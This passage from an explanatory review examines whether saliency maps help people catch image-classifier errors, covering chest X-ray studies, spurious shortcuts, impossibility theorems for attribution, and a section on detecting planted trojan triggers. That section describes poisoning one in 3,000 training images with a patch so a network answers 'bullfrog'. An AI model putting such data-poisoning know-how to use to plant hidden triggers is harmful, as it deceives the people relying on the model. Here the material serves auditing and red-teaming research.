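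The heatmaps look better on ordinary ImageNet photographs. After weighting the results to match the usual mix of easy and hard images, Nguyen and colleagues found that people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence and 80.8% for a fixed confidence cutoff with no person involved. However, people beat the cutoff by about 6 to 8 points with all three kinds of heatmap, including the map of the main object, which comes from a separate network and doesn't depend on the classifier. The heatmaps may have helped by directing people's attention to the object, without giving them any information about the model.

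### Medical images

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays. They tested both models at the training hospital and at two others, in the United States and Vietnam, with 303,768 decisions per model. For each decision, they measured how strongly the saliency map concentrated on a particular region of the chest. They added this measurement to an error detector based on the model's confidence.

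The addition never improved the detector's area under the curve by more than 0.011. This area is the chance that the detector ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random correct decision, so guessing would score 0.5. For the convolutional network, the relation between the map and correctness reversed between hospitals, which made the detector worse when it was moved from one hospital to another.

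This is a problem for simple rules about reading heatmaps. For example, *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* advises radiologists to doubt a prediction when the heatmap focuses beyond the tumour's edges. This advice may suit the data it came from, but a hospital should check it against its own cases first. A prediction can also be wrong when the map is in the right place. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* describes a cancer to which the model gave a probability of only 0.087, although the saliency map overlapped the lesion.

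The most positive result comes from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But the reading with heatmaps always came second, and no control group read the images twice without them, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

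A similar difficulty affects *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which showed readers a heatmap and then the model's diagnosis. When the model was right, readers were significantly more accurate after seeing both than before seeing either, so this comparison doesn't show whether the heatmap contributed to the improvement.

Other studies measured people's opinions of saliency maps. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave the maps the lowest average score of the explanations they tried. One objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. High ratings wouldn't show that the students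 could spot a wrong classification.

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a map seemed to help clinicians recognise Noonan syndrome in one photograph by drawing their attention to the slant of the eyes. The researchers picked this photograph because clinicians who saw explanations and those who didn't differed so much on it, so it shows how a map can help but not how often maps help.

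These studies don't overturn the earlier results. The largest found almost no benefit beyond the model's confidence, and the experiment with the clearest gain lacked an adequate control.

### Finding a planted trigger

A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans to test 16 saliency methods. They pasted a 64 by 64 pixel patch into one in every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. One such patch, a smiley emoji, then made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

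One test used a ResNet-50, a VGG-19 and 100 photographs containing a trigger patch. It measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each method's map and the patch's true location. The only baseline was an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, Shapley value sampling, feature ablation, feature permutation and the plain gradient beat it on average, but only modestly. Like occlusion, all of these except the plain gradient are gradient-free. KernelSHAP, the remaining gradient-free method, did not beat the edge detector on average.

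This is encouraging for occlusion, but the test suited it because the trigger was one compact block covering 8% of the image, the kind of evidence a sliding square finds best. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large ones and sets of features. A correct map can also score poorly on their measure. If the network responded only to one quarter of the emoji, a map that marked exactly that quarter would have a correlation of 0.48 with the whole patch.

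The test was also easier than real debugging, because every photograph contained the trigger. In practice, the trigger may not appear in any image the user has. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one of these mistakes couldn't show the patch, because the image didn't contain it.

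Saliency maps do sometimes point to a fault. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to rely on a marker in one corner. Its accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell in that corner in 92% of images even when the marker was missing. Occlusion might not reproduce this, because covering an already empty corner may not change the score.

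To find triggers without such images, Casper and colleagues used methods that generate pictures designed to produce the suspicious answer. They tested nine of these methods on 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Even with the best methods, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, though guessing would be right only one time in eight.

### Finding a shortcut without knowing what to look for

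In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the user doesn't already suspect a particular fault. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class.

They first added the signal to images from other classes to check whether each network had learned the shortcut. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class paired with the signal, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

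The four saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested all use gradients. When an image contained the tag, the maps usually marked it, but they also marked it for networks that didn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The plain gradient's maps scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal one, so a bright tag on such a map is no evidence of a shortcut. Occlusion should be less prone to this error, since hiding a tag that the network ignores should barely change the network's output, but the researchers didn't test it.

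All four methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the signal and concluded that the maps wouldn't alert a user. Their results are less clear-cut, because the maps did differ for three of the four methods in the tag experiments. The similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to it by their own guide. But a user normally has only the faulty network and nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown.

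Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations or a warning about shortcuts, the median was 4 for both the normal and the spurious network. With SmoothGrad maps, the median stayed at 4 for the normal network and fell to 3, the middle of the scale, for the spurious one. It was still 3 when people were also warned about shortcuts. The spurious network's median fell to 2 only when people got both the warning and results from TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names.

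### What an attribution can't establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these failures don't depend on the user. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness, called efficiency for Shapley values: the attributions add up to the score minus the average score on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

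SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose the score f depends only on the brightness of a watermark, which is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(0.8) − f(0). If f(0.8) is 5 and f(0) is 0, the attribution is 5, whether the score is rising, falling or flat near 0.8. If f(0) were 5 instead, the attribution would drop to zero, even if the model behaved the same way near 0.8.

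Linearity extends this example to images with many features, because a model may depend on just one of them. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, there is then a model that has both. So if a user has to decide between two possible behaviours from the attribution alone, no decision rule can be guaranteed to beat guessing:

chance of correctly confirming one behaviour + chance of correctly detecting the other ≤ 1,

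where each chance is the worst case over the models with that behaviour. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin already gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The theorem applies to classes of models that can vary freely away from the image, which includes ordinary neural networks but not linear models. It doesn't prove that the networks people train in practice behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on three datasets of small images, where SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. The experiments tested what happens when one pixel changes by up to 10% of its range, which is a much finer question than whether a region matters.

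The wheels and the pear are a simpler example. Their Shapley values are the same, so someone who had only those values couldn't tell whether hiding one part would barely change the score or reduce it to zero.

The theorem doesn't rule out answering a question about the model with a single query. Occlusion and RISE aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but this doesn't guarantee that their maps answer any particular question. The safest questions are those the query answers directly, such as how far the score falls when a given square is turned grey. That measurement doesn't show what would happen with another fill or in another photograph.

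Bilodeau and colleagues prove that direct queries also work for some wider questions. Suppose the score never changes faster than a feature does, and we want to know whether changing that feature by up to 0.05 can change the score by at least 0.01. By their formula, five random queries have at least a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of detecting such an effect. The number of queries needed grows quickly when features act together, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels.

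*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The result applies when equally good models can rely on different features.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Despite these results, people can still use saliency maps more modestly, to choose what to test, and then rely on new images for evidence. Adebayo and colleagues come close to this when they recommend making maps for images that contain the suspected signal, and for the class that goes with it. But their maps also marked tags that the network ignored, so a map alone can't confirm the suspicion.

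A user can test whether a network relies on a spurious feature by adding that feature to other images. Suppose a map of a hand X-ray highlights a hospital tag. The user pastes the tag into 100 X-rays from other classes and counts how many predictions switch to the suspected class. If 90 switch, the network relies on the tag, but if only two do, the map was probably a false alarm. The check takes only 100 queries and needs only the model's labels. To test whether the husky classifier relies on snow, the user could photograph or generate huskies on snow and wolves on grass.

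A single saliency map may highlight something that matters in only one photograph, so it helps to look for patterns across many photographs. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) combines saliency maps with named image segments, such as the eyes of Chihuahuas, and tabulates how much each kind of segment influences the model. The tables can show that a model relies on backgrounds or watermarks even when its accuracy on unfamiliar test images barely changes.

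*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) does this without gradients by removing one patch token at a time from a vision transformer and looking for important patches outside the box around the object. On ImageNet, networks with the same architecture relied on shortcuts to very different degrees depending on how they were trained. But evidence outside the box can be legitimate, like the tap above the sink, so a person still has to judge whether it is.

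Maps used this way can make some wrong suggestions, provided that enough are right to justify the time spent testing them. A fair comparison would give one group saliency maps and another the model's mistakes alongside similar training images, then count how many real faults each group found. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the group with similar images would do well, at least for everyday objects.

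New tests can only check hypotheses that someone has thought of. A blurred background may never stand out on a map, and the user may have no images that contain a trigger. Developers can also build models that give misleading explanations, so a map that shows nothing suspicious is not evidence that a model is sound.
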